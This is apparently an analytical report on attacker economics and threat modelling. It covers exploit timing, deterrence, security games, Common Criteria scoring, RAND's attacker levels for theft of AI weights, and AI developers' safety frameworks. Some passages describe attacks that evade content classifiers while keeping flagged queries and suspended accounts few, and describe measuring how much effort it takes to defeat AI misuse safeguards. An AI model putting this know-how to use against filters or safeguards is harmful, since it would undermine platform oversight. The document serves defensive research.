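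| Lowest stakes at which the owner uses the exploit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the exploit | 5.88 | 6.32 | 6.52 | 6.37 | 5.64 | 3.88 |

Using the exploit this year lowers its expected future value by $w(P-S)V$, which is 2.64 under the best policy. Stakes of 3 are enough to cover that loss, but stakes of 1 or 2 are not. The loss comes from the risk of detection and is separate from the fixed cost of developing the exploit, which the owner has already paid.

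Waiting is even more valuable when a few situations matter far more than the rest. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the best policy is to wait for 16, which makes the exploit worth 24.6 instead of 17.6. A thief who sells stolen card numbers faces about the same stakes every day, so he should use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

Low persistence favours early use. Axelrod and Iliev expected owners to use exploits sooner as more people searched for flaws, because someone else might find the same flaw first. In the first example, immediate use becomes the best policy if persistence falls to 0.5 and stealth stays the same. AI systems that find hundreds of bugs in one browser release may be lowering persistence in this way.

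The four historical cases that Axelrod and Iliev discuss do little to test the model, because an analyst who estimates the parameters after the event can make almost any timing fit. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, depended on four secret flaws, so its persistence was probably low, and it stayed hidden for 17 months. Its prompt use therefore fits the model. But they also count Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco as a fit, although the victim noticed it quickly, because they judge that the stakes were high. They explain routine Chinese espionage by either low persistence or high stealth.

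The model gives defenders a reason not to judge their safety by a quiet period, because an attacker may be saving an exploit for a crisis.

### Queries that raise an alarm

Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a content filter can submit altered versions and see which ones it blocks. Researchers have usually ranked such attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, count flagged queries separately, because a blocked image can get the sender's account suspended:

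$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

In tests of existing attacks, the filter flagged at least half of each attack's queries. New attacks designed after these tests get fewer queries flagged but make more harmless ones, and one of them was tried on a commercial filter for sexual images.

| | Existing attack | Attack designed to avoid flags |
|---|---|---|
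| Total queries | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts needed, at seven flags each | 25 | 12 |

The existing attack uses fewer queries in total but needs twice as many accounts. On these figures, it becomes the more expensive attack once a flag adds more than about 0.92 times the basic cost of a query. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

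Some attacks need far more queries to avoid being flagged. When the attacker has to keep the overall change to the image small, rather than the largest change to any pixel, the stealthiest attack reduced flagged queries by a third to nearly a half but needed at least 350 times as many queries in total. That trade makes sense only if flagged queries are extremely expensive. Attackers may get better at it, though. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports improvements of up to 40 per cent over existing attacks in some settings with unequal query costs.

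The numbers of accounts were calculated rather than measured, because the commercial filter did not penalise anyone for submitting forbidden images. Real platforms may be harder to fool than the calculation suggests. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert defenders. A platform that noticed twelve new accounts submitting versions of the same image could close them all.

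Penalties for flagged queries could make the spam attack described earlier, in which 25,000 test messages cost about $2.50, much more expensive. Suppose the filter blocked half of the messages and the provider closed each account after seven blocked messages. The spammer would need nearly 1,800 accounts, which at $1 each would cost over 700 times as much as the messages.

### Whether offenders respond to risk

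Criminologists have studied deterrence for much longer than security researchers. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more than the severity of punishment. Penalties in Florida rise sharply at 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law was an exception, with arrest rates about 20 per cent lower among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious offence. Evidence on policing is more consistent. In one randomised experiment, police doubled patrols at crime hot spots, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

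In the inspection game, too, certainty matters more than severity, because a detected attacker loses the prize as well as suffering the penalty. At a detection probability of 0.5, raising it by a tenth lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 8, while raising the penalty by a tenth lowers it by 3. Nagin adds that arrest has informal consequences, such as family disapproval and the loss of a job, which may be worse than the sentence. NSI (2024) ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity, and notes that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect whether they break rules.

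These findings may not apply well to cybercrime. Nagin thinks police deter mainly by being visible where someone might commit a crime, and most online crime has no such place. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less.

### Takedowns and warnings

The most detailed evidence on cybercrime is about "booters", websites that flood a victim's connection with traffic for a few dollars a month. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two waves of police action against them. In December 2022 police seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating, and arrested several suspected operators. In May 2023 they seized 13 more domains.

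After the first wave, attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but they recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. Just over half the booters seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. All those seized in the second came back, typically within two days. The returning sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, so new booters or other methods probably supplied the attacks that followed. The police may not have caused all of the brief fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

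Attacks may fall after a takedown because customers find the site gone, rather than because they are deterred. An earlier British campaign gives clearer evidence of deterrence because it removed no tools. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and appears to have stopped the growth in attacks on British targets for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

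Many booter customers had wrongly believed the service was legal, so the warnings may have worked by correcting a mistake that professional criminals don't make. Vu and colleagues found that by 2023 forum users expressed more fear of arrest than five years earlier, and that some operators had left the market. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper post by some of the same researchers, says it would be a win if booters lost their teenage customers and served only committed criminals.

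Ransomware gangs have more money at stake and seem harder to discourage. Police took over the infrastructure of the LockBit gang in February 2024. Within a week, according to SC Media, a new group called RansomHub was listing victims, and another gang, Qilin, almost doubled the number it listed that month. Detection can still be expensive for a gang. *Law Enforcement Strikes BlackSuit (Royal) Ransomware, Seizing Funds and Infrastructure* (Flores Bustamante, 2025) describes a July 2025 operation that took four servers, nine domains and over $1 million in cryptocurrency from one group. This doesn't show that anyone else decided against an attack.

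### Attackers with little to lose

An attacker can be punished only if they are identified and a court is willing to act. The security company Sophos (2024) suspects that many ransomware leaders live in countries that are unable or unwilling to prosecute attacks on Western victims. For leaders in those countries, the penalty $F$ is close to zero. In the inspection game, removing the penalty raises the detection probability needed to deter an attacker from 0.5 to 0.8.

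Anonymity weakens covert security even more. If cheaters face no penalty when caught and can easily take a new identity, they can keep trying, and at a deterrence factor of $\varepsilon = 9/10$ they will need ten attempts on average to succeed. Only $\varepsilon = 1$ removes the incentive, and in the strongest version of covert security, $\varepsilon = 1$ is equivalent to full security against malicious parties.

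Automation could have a similar effect on closed accounts. If a program can open new accounts for almost nothing, needing 25 of them instead of 12 hardly matters. The threat of arrest doesn't deter a program, so punishment can work only if the police can trace its operator. The studies of booters and street crime concern people who decide whether to offend, and provide no estimate for software that attacks with little supervision.

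Losses that don't depend on identity still apply to all these attackers. A hacker whom no court can reach loses as much from a patched hole as anyone else. But an attacker who needs an exploit only once loses nothing if the defender patches the hole afterwards.

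## Choosing a defence when the attacker's payoffs are uncertain

A defender deciding how often to check for attacks may not know whether the attacker has anything to lose. In the inspection game, a detection probability of 0.5 deters the attacker described there, but not one who will attack at any detection rate. Suppose the defender could face either attacker and has to commit to a rate $p$ before finding out which.

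If the rate $p$ is at least 0.5, the defender loses $100p$ to the deterrable attacker and $200 - 100p$ to the undeterrable one. Lower rates deter neither attacker, and the defender loses more than 150 to either. The best rate depends on how the defender treats its uncertainty about which attacker it faces.

A worst-case defender minimises the larger of the two losses. This is always $200 - 100p$, so the defender checks everything and loses 100.

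A Bayesian defender gives the undeterrable attacker a probability $\pi$ and minimises the expected loss:

$$(1-\pi)\,100p + \pi\,(200-100p) = 200\pi + 100p\,(1-2\pi)$$

This rises with $p$ if $\pi$ is below one half, so the best choice is 0.5. If $\pi$ is above one half, it falls with $p$ and the best choice is 1.

A third approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the defender's loss beyond what it would have suffered if it had known which attacker it faced. With that knowledge, it would lose 50 to the deterrable attacker and 100 to the undeterrable one. The regrets are therefore $100p - 50$ and $100 - 100p$, and the larger of them is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 0.75$.

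| Rule | Detection probability | Loss to deterrable attacker | Loss to undeterrable attacker | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Bayesian, $\pi$ below ½ | 0.5 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Bayesian, $\pi$ above ½ | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | 75 | 125 | 25 |

If $\pi$ is 0.3, the expected loss is 80 at a rate of 0.5, 90 at 0.75 and 100 at 1. A defender who uses the regret rule picks 0.75 and so expects to lose 10 more than at 0.5, but doesn't have to estimate $\pi$. The defender still has to decide which attackers to consider. Adding one whom no court can punish, and who therefore stops only at 0.8, raises the minimax-regret rate to 0.8, however unlikely that attacker is. A very unlikely attacker would hardly ever change the Bayesian choice.

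### Distributions and intervals

Security games apply the same rules to many targets. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the attacker has one of several types, each with its own payoffs, and the defender knows the probability $\pi_\theta$ of each type $\theta$. The defender solves

$$\max_d \sum_\theta \pi_\theta\, u_D\big(d,\, BR_\theta(d)\big)$$

With one attacker type, the standard method finds the best commitment that makes the attacker choose a given target, repeats this for every target and keeps the best result. With several types, it has to consider every combination of targets the types might choose. Eight terminals and ten types give over a billion combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the general problem is NP-hard.

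A defender who can't assign probabilities may still be able to put limits on the attacker's payoffs. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, let the payoffs be any in a set $\mathcal U$ and choose the commitment that does best against the worst of them:

$$\max_d\, \min_{u_A \in \mathcal U}\, u_D\big(d,\, BR_{u_A}(d)\big)$$

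Suppose the prize in the inspection game is worth somewhere between 80 and 120 to the attacker, not exactly 100. The deterrence threshold is then between 0.43 and 0.56. A defender who commits to checking at a rate just above 0.56 deters every attacker in that range and loses about 56, compared with 50 if the prize were known to be 100. If the prize might be worth 1,000, the defender has to check 92 per cent of the time. As the upper limit rises further, the required rate approaches 1, which is the worst-case plan.

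Kroer and colleagues study games with several moves. They show that if each of the attacker's payoffs is known only to lie within its own interval, the optimisation problem is about the same size as when the payoffs are known exactly. Such problems can still take a long time to solve.

The regret rule also works with intervals. If $V(d,u_A)$ is what the defender gets from commitment $d$ against an attacker with payoffs $u_A$, the defender solves

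$$\min_d\, \max_{u_A \in \mathcal U}\, \Big[\max_{d'} V(d',u_A) - V(d,u_A)\Big]$$

*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) includes methods that use regret to help estimate unknown payoffs. Regret also measures how much a defender could gain by learning the attacker's payoffs. In the two-attacker game, a defender who checks at a rate of 0.75 would save 25 by learning which attacker it faces, whichever it is.

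### Attackers who nearly best-respond

An attacker may also misjudge the coverage or fail to find the best target. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, cover all these possibilities with a single number, $\delta$. They assume that the attacker might choose any action whose payoff is within $\delta$ of the best one, and that it will be whichever of these hurts the defender most:

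$$\max_d\; \min_{a \in BR_\delta(d)} u_D(d,a), \qquad BR_\delta(d) = \Big\{a : u_A(d,a) > \max_{a'} u_A(d,a') - \delta\Big\}$$

In the bank's game, if the bank watches transfers with probability $x$, the thief prefers points to transfers by a margin of $2x - 1$. To rule out a raid on transfers, the bank must make this margin at least $\delta$, so it needs $x = (1+\delta)/2$.

| Tolerance $\delta$ | How often the bank watches transfers | Bank's guaranteed payoff |
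|---|---|---|
| 0 (ties favour the bank) | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0.02 | 51% | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Above 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

With a tolerance above 1, the bank can't rule out a raid on transfers even by watching them all the time. Watching them is then pointless, so the bank returns to its maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that in every game the defender's guaranteed payoff lies between the Stackelberg and maximin values and never rises as $\delta$ increases. The worst-case model is therefore the extreme case, in which the defender trusts none of its information about the attacker's payoffs.

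A small tolerance usually lowers the defender's payoff only slightly. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and, for each of the attacker's actions, the defender has a strategy under which the attacker prefers that action to every other by at least $\Delta$. Allowing for a $\delta$ smaller than $\Delta$ then lowers the defender's payoff by at most $\delta/\Delta$. But the defender has to plan for the tolerance. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both the ordinary Stackelberg strategy and the maximin strategy guarantee at least 0.25 less than the robust one. They also prove that closely approximating the robust strategy is NP-hard, though it is practical when the attacker has only a few actions.

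### Quantal response

Treating every near-best action as equally likely to be the attacker's choice ignores the fact that people make small mistakes more often than large ones. Quantal response models this by making the chance of attacking target $j$ proportional to $e^{\lambda U_j}$, where $U_j$ is the attacker's expected payoff there:

$$\Pr(j) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

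At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the attacker gets closer to a best response. If two targets are worth 1 and 0.9, the attacker chooses the better one 52 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 88 per cent at $\lambda = 20$. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the units of payoff, so a value estimated in one game may not suit another.

At $\lambda = 20$, a bank that watches transfers 51 per cent of the time earns 1.69 on average, not 2.49, because the thief raids transfers about 40 per cent of the time. The bank's best rate against this thief is 61 per cent, which earns 2.37. At $\lambda = 1$, the thief responds so weakly to coverage that the bank should never watch transfers, as in the maximin strategy.

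### Experiments with people

Defences based on quantal response did well enough in early experiments to become the leading way of dealing with human attackers. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed an alternative, MATCH, that doesn't predict which mistakes people will make. It limits the harm from a mistake to $\beta$ times what the mistake costs the attacker. If $a^*$ is the attacker's best response, then for every other action $a$,

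$$u_D(d,a^*) - u_D(d,a) \;\le\; \beta\,\big[u_A(d,a^*) - u_A(d,a)\big]$$

If the thief raids transfers instead of points, the bank's payoff always falls by 2 and the thief's falls by $2x - 1$. With $\beta = 4$, the bank has to watch transfers at least 75 per cent of the time.

Nguyen, Pita and colleagues report in *Modeling human adversary decision making in security games* that MATCH significantly outperformed quantal-response defences against human players, even when researchers had plenty of data on people's choices. This result raised doubts about whether modelling attackers' behaviour was worthwhile.

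The model may simply have been using the wrong payoffs. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum:

$$\hat U_j = w_1 x_j + w_2 R_j + w_3 P_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the coverage of target $j$, $R_j$ the reward for a successful attack and $P_j$ the penalty for a failed one. Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices. De Nittis and Trovò report that a model with these weights predicts attacks better than expected payoffs do, and describe MATCH as the best algorithm only up to 2013. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the experiments, *Beyond Best Response*, that MATCH can still win when the behavioural model's parameters are badly calibrated.

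A model of this kind can fit the data and still mislead the defender. In later experiments with repeated attacks, people avoided heavily guarded targets but attacked ones with low to moderate coverage. The estimated weight on coverage was nevertheless positive, which wrongly implied that guards attracted attackers. De Nittis and Trovò describe a refinement in which people underweight low and medium probabilities of capture and overweight high ones. People also tended to return to targets similar to those where they had succeeded and avoid targets similar to those where they had failed, so weights estimated only once may go out of date.

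The most accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to the best defence. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) compares training a model to predict attacks with training it to maximise the defender's resulting payoff. The data came from earlier experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, with 44 games in each setting and 30 to 45 attacks per game. Training for the defender's payoff did better except with eight targets and fewer than ten training games. Its advantage in the eight-target games reached 33 per cent with 20 training games. The comparison relies on an earlier estimate of how people respond to coverage, because nobody attacked the new defences.

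Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) point out in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* that researchers haven't agreed on which model of human error is most accurate. They trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from the defender's strategy, without giving it the attacker's payoffs or type of error. The attackers were simulated, and training took 5,000 examples per game, far more than most defenders could collect about serious attacks.

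### Insurance against a misjudged attacker

Rahman and colleagues studied what happens when a defender plans for quantal response but has the wrong $\lambda$, or when the attacker doesn't follow quantal response. In their game, the defender decides where to place decoys in a computer network and the attacker picks a machine. The study uses real vulnerabilities but simulated attackers.

They attribute the advantage of planning for quantal response mainly to ties. The ordinary Stackelberg strategy often leaves several targets equally attractive and relies on the attacker picking the one the defender prefers. In the bank's game, watching transfers half the time would earn the bank 2.5 if the thief broke the tie in the bank's favour. A quantal thief would raid each target half the time, whatever the value of $\lambda$, and the bank would earn 1.5.

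In the main game, with 16 machines, the ordinary strategy left five machines equally attractive to the attacker. Its predicted payoff was −76.92, but its payoff against quantal attackers was about −77.4. Planning for quantal response did better for all 36 combinations of assumed and actual $\lambda$, by 0.03 to 0.49 points. It also did better in all 108 combinations in the other three games. In one of those games, the ordinary strategy's payoff was about 17 points lower than predicted, because the tied targets differed much more in value to the defender.

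A strategy designed for $\lambda = 2$ also beat the ordinary one against 12 of 18 simulated attackers, including some whose errors followed a different pattern. It roughly tied against two and lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four, who usually or always picked the single target that the ordinary strategy assumed they would. Designing for a whole range of $\lambda$ raised the average payoff in the main game only from −77.25 to −77.22.

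The defender gives up little for this protection, but also gained little in the main game, where the average gain of 0.19 points was about a quarter of 1 per cent of the defender's loss. Rahman and colleagues' headline gains of 46 to 175 per cent come from a separate test in which they rescaled the payoffs for each set of parameters. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale's zero point. The game also has only one round, so the attackers can't learn from experience.

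### Attackers who dislike risk

An attacker may know all the probabilities and still avoid the target with the highest average payoff because it is too risky. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, lets each side have its own attitude to risk. In the main example, a player values an uncertain payoff $X$ at

$$\rho_\theta(X) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta X}\big]$$

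where a higher $\theta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. A fair coin toss for 0 or 1 is worth almost 0.5 when $\theta$ is close to zero, 0.38 at $\theta = 1$ and 0.14 at $\theta = 5$. As $\theta$ grows, the value approaches the worst outcome, so a worst-case attitude to chance is also an extreme of this model.

Sinha applied the model to anti-poaching patrols, using 1,592 locations of elephants wearing GPS collars in Lobéké National Park. More risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more areas, so patrols could concentrate on the areas where elephants were most common. Strategies based on the earliest 70 per cent of the locations did at least about as well as strategies that ignored risk when both were tested on the rest. The gains were clearest when each patrol covered one area and the poachers were strongly risk-averse. When patrols could visit several areas, the gains were close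 to zero.

These tests used simulated poachers who responded optimally. Computing even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard, and the guarantee for Sinha's faster method depends on the search finding the global optimum. The defender also has to know the poachers' $\theta$, which may be harder to estimate than the elephants' locations.

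## Threat models that state the attacker's resources

A defender who cannot estimate an attacker's payoffs or attitude to risk may still have a fair idea of the attacker's money, time, skill and access. People who write security standards therefore often define a class of attacker by its resources, which form an attack budget with several parts. They then assume the worst within that class, so a defence has to withstand every attack those resources allow. NIST's post-quantum categories do this for computing power alone.

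### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard for testing the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Independent evaluators score each attack by adding up points for five things the attacker needs, and the total is called the attack potential. The table applies the main steps of the scale to an invented attack on a chip.

| Factor | Points | Attack on the chip | Score |
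|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 up to a day, 1 up to a week, 4 up to a month, 10 up to three months, 19 over six months | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 layman, 3 proficient, 6 expert, 8 experts in several fields | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 public, 3 restricted, 7 sensitive, 11 critical | Documents shared under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 unlimited, 1 easy, 4 moderate, 10 difficult | 30 sample chips | 4 |
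| Equipment | 0 standard, 4 specialised, 7 bespoke, 9 several bespoke kinds | Power analysis tools | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **21** |

A total of 0 to 9 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate and 20 to 24 as High. To pass at the highest level of the standard, a product must withstand every attack that scores below 25. The chip therefore fails at that level but could pass one level down, where a product only has to withstand attacks that score below 20.

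Within these limits, the evaluators assume the worst case. They can't exclude an attack just because its method is unusual. If an attacker could replace time with expertise or equipment, they score the less demanding combination.

The standard also includes a worked example of an attack that takes no skill. Users of an unguarded terminal log in with a number of four to six digits, all different and not in sequence. The evaluators assume that the user picks only four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities, so the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after six failures but resets its count every five minutes, so the attacker can make 60 guesses an hour and succeeds in about 42 hours. The attack scores 1 point for time and 0 for everything else, and the product fails at every level. For the attack to score 10 points through time alone, the terminal would have to make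 it take more than two months by allowing only about 41 guesses a day instead of 1,440.

Common Criteria says that these values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Adding them up treats very different obstacles as equal. Three months of work scores the same as access that is difficult to get, though some attackers have plenty of time and no access. The score also only partly accounts for detection. An attack that needs long access scores higher partly because someone may notice it, but the score doesn't depend on what happens to an attacker who gets caught.

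### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND, a US research organisation, applied a similar idea to theft from AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A model's weights are the parameters it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints and uses the same levels.

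| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy opportunities | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

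The levels describe operations, so a government can mount an OC2 attack on a minor target and an OC5 attack on a major one. Insiders have much less money than a syndicate, but they are also in OC3 because they already have access and defending against them costs about as much.

Each level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. The claims get more cautious at higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states.

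To decide what each security level requires, RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each level of attacker. Protection against a method generally starts at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight methods were probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed much less about these stronger attackers, and RAND warns that its assessments may underestimate them because most of their operations never become public.

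Each score applies to a single operation. Suppose an SL4 system stops 90 per cent of OC4 operations, which would count as "most" of them. If five such operations target the same company, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41 per cent. RAND estimates that the most capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

RAND describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum, but the attacker's budget rises a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5. A company's SL4 rating therefore doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker with $100 million.

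### Attackers named in AI developers' frameworks

Some AI developers publish frameworks that state which attackers their security should stop. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which applied to its more capable models. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. RAND counts a senior researcher who steals the model weights as an OC3 attacker, so a company could meet ASL-3 without claiming to stop every OC3 attacker.

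Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, in February. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's security now has to cover insider threats, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. The recommendation names RAND's SL4, but recommending SL4 to everyone is a much weaker statement than claiming to have reached it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic argues some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, still opens with recommendations for the industry.

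Frameworks also cover people who misuse a model through its ordinary interface, and may define these attackers by skill. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the threshold for biological and chemical risks in OpenAI's 2025 framework. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This definition limits the attacker's knowledge but not their time or money, so a well-funded group of novices would qualify.

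In May 2026, OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has risk tiers for four kinds of harm, including cyber offence and loss of control, and deals with security separately. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that the company was preparing a new version.

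### From effort to risk

A developer can use a threshold like OpenAI's to decide when to add safeguards against misuse, but not to judge whether they are strong enough. Murray and colleagues object that developers who rely on such thresholds never measure the risk itself, so they can't know how much their safeguards reduce it. A developer could instead measure the effort it takes to defeat the safeguards and estimate the harm that would remain. The results could support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy.

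Measuring the effort an attack takes is similar to attack-potential scoring. Testers of known skill try to get help that the safeguards should block, and the developer records their hours and expenses. If they succeed after 40 hours, an equally skilled attacker needs about 40 hours at most, and may need fewer if the testers missed a quicker way. Failure is harder to interpret, because even if ten testers each spend 40 hours and none succeeds, a similar attacker's chance of success in the same time could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

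The developer then needs a model of who would make that effort. Murray and colleagues break risk down into four factors, which in the simplest case multiply:

$$\text{annual harm} = N\,a\,p\,D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage if it does. As an example with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people a year each make one attempt at a crime that does $1 million of damage if it succeeds. Their chance of success is 1 per cent without a model's help and 5 per cent with it. Now add a safeguard that takes 40 hours to defeat, and suppose that those who give up on the model still attempt the crime without it.

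| Situation | People who get the model's help | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | $10 million |
| Model without safeguards | 1,000 | $50 million |
| Safeguard, one in ten persists for 40 hours | 100 | $14 million |
| Safeguard, half persist for 40 hours | 500 | $30 million |

In the third row, the safeguard prevents $36 million of the $40 million in harm that the model would have added. If half the attackers persist, it prevents only $20 million, although the testers would measure 40 hours in both cases.

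The developer's speed of response matters too. If someone published an effortless way past the safeguard, harm would return to a rate of $50 million a year until the developer fixed it. If one in ten attackers persisted the rest of the time, a month's delay would raise that year's expected harm from $14 million to $17 million.

The number of attackers and how hard they will try are much more difficult to establish than the hours. When Murray and colleagues asked experts how AI would affect each factor in a ransomware scenario, estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage varied far more than estimates of the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

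Each of their nine scenarios pairs a kind of attacker with an aim, such as ransomware at OC3 or disruption of infrastructure at OC4, which shows how to use attacker levels without ignoring motives. In seven of the nine, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk, but they didn't consistently help either weaker or stronger attackers more.

### Resources that change hands

Attackers trade capabilities, so a defender who plans for one level of attacker may face the capabilities of a higher one. Lusthaus (2025) describes online marketplaces where coders, managers and street criminals meet and do business. An OC1 amateur with a $1,000 budget could rent one of the exploit kits that Allodi found, at about $700 for three weeks. According to INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, state-backed groups also buy from criminal markets that sell malware and access to hacked computers.

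Tools also leak. RAND cites a 2017 case in which WikiLeaks released what it said were the CIA's hacking tools. AI models can leak too, and RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. If a thief at OC4 stole a model's weights and put them online, a novice could use the model without spending any of the 40 hours in the example above, so misuse safeguards depend on the weights staying secure.

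Common Criteria recognises that an attacker may need little expertise once someone else has distributed an easy tool. If the expert who broke the chip sold a script that let anyone repeat the attack in an hour with an ordinary computer, the buyer's effort would score at most 1 point instead of 21. Smartcard evaluators allow for this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition. But Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) tells them to add the two scores. On the scale shown by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, an attack can earn 22 points for the time, expertise and inside knowledge needed to discover it, however easy it is to repeat. An attack with a high total may therefore still be easy to repeat on a million identical cards, and GlobalPlatform calls attacks that scale "catastrophic".

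Automation has a similar effect. If AI makes some of the work of an attack ten times cheaper, an OC2 attacker's $10,000 buys as much of that work as $100,000 did before. A defender who keeps the same budget figures for years without reassessing what they buy will then underestimate the attacker.

### Whether the target is worth attacking

A defender who knows an attacker's resources still doesn't know whether the attacker will use them. Common Criteria treats motivation as part of attack potential but gives no points for it, because the value of an asset is subjective and hard to translate into a likelihood of attack. The evaluators let the developer decide which attackers a product should resist.

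Comparing RAND's budgets with the value of its weights can mislead a company making this decision. RAND points out that states reuse the tools they develop, so one more attack costs much less than building the capability from nothing. Suppose the weights are worth $5 million to a foreign government. A $10 million operation looks unprofitable, but if it would add only $200,000 to the government's costs, it is worthwhile at any chance of success above 4 per cent. The government might still decline, because its specialists could be attacking something more valuable.

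Planning for too strong an attacker also places a heavy burden on a company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which an employee can give away in conversation. At the two highest levels, companies would probably have to vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communication. They don't say which companies should do this. They suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2 if it judges that attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

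## When assuming the worst case is justified

Even after choosing how strong an attacker to plan for, a defender can assume the worst about some things and not others. Cryptographers, for example, have long assumed the worst about what the attacker knows without assuming that the attacker has unlimited resources.

### An attacker who knows the system

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the method must not need to be secret and, as *Kerckhoffs' Principle* translates it, "having it fall into the enemy's hands should not cause problems". Only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon stated the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

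Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes that the enemy knows which system is in use, though real codebreakers often don't, and defends this assumption in two ways. First, the choice of system can count as part of the key. If a sender secretly picks one of three equally likely types of cipher, this adds only $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, to the key. Second, the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and it is also realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually find out the system.

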